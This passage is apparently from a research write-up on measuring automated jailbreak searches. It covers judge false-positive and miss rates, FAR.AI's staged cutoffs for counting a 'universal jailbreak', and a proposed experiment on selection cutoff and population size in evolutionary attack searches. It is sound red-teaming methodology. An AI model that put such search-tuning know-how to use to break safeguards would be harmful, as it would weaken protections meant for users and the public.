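A second judge helps most when its errors are independent of the first judge's. In the example with 585 positives, a second judge with the same error rates would keep 81 of the 90 real successes and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining positives would be real. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false positives, only 25% would be real, so people still need to check a sample.

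Reporting results at a full set of cutoffs doesn't remove the effects of the search. If the search stopped attacks early, the measured share reaching higher scores will be too low. Two targets may also have faced different attacks if the search adapted to each. Running the same saved attacks against both tests how they handle those attacks, while running the full search on each tests how they hold up against an adaptive attacker.

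FAR.AI's leaderboard uses separate search and reporting cutoffs. Timm and colleagues first tried 1,500 attacks on eight harmful goals in each domain. An attack advanced if it succeeded on at least half of those goals, and then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new ones. To count as a "universal jailbreak", it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 goals in the domain.

The lenient first stage loses few good attacks. Ignoring judge errors, an attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. One that works on 25% has an 11% chance of passing it by luck, but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. The 72 goals in the final stage include the 32 used earlier, so the success rate on the other 40 would be a less biased estimate.

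The final cutoff is stricter than it looks because the judge misses many real successes. With a miss rate of 23.6%, an attack that worked on all 72 goals would have a recorded success rate of about 76% on average. If the misses were independent, it would fall short of the cutoff about a third of the time. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, such an attack would pass about 10% of the time. The judge may miss fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce, but a count of zero in biology is still weaker evidence of safety than the same count in cybersecurity.

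### Testing cutoff and population size together

A direct test of the breeding theory would try every combination of cutoff and population size, as the fruit-fly experiment did. For example, a team could keep 10%, 25% or 50% of attacks in searches with 20, 100 or 500 attacks per round. If every search had the same budget of 10,000 attacks, the smallest populations would run for 500 rounds and the largest for 20.

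The formula used earlier for searches that rewrite single parents predicts these gains, in units of the first-round gain per unit of selection intensity:

| Attacks per round | Rounds | Keep 10% | Keep 25% | Keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 17.5 | 31.2 | 34.6 |
| 500 | 20 | 29.2 | 23.6 | 15.4 |

Keeping half should work best in the two smaller populations, and keeping 10% in the largest. The formula doesn't account for a language model inventing new kinds of attack, which could reduce the disadvantage of strict selection in small populations. If the strict cutoff worked best at every size, breeding theory would be a poor guide to choosing a cutoff.

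The team should keep the target and all other settings fixed, and rescore the final attacks with a second judge. It should then compare average scores, success rates at several reporting cutoffs, and the number of attack families in equal-sized samples of confirmed successes from each search. Comparing only the highest scores would favour whichever search had the luckiest result.

Each combination also needs several random seeds. Suppose keeping 10% works better in the largest population and keeping 50% works better in the smallest, each by one standard deviation between runs. Eight seeds per combination would give about an 80% chance of detecting that reversal. The full test would take 72 runs and 720,000 attacks. Testing only 10% and 50% in the smallest and largest populations would take 32 runs and 320,000 attacks.
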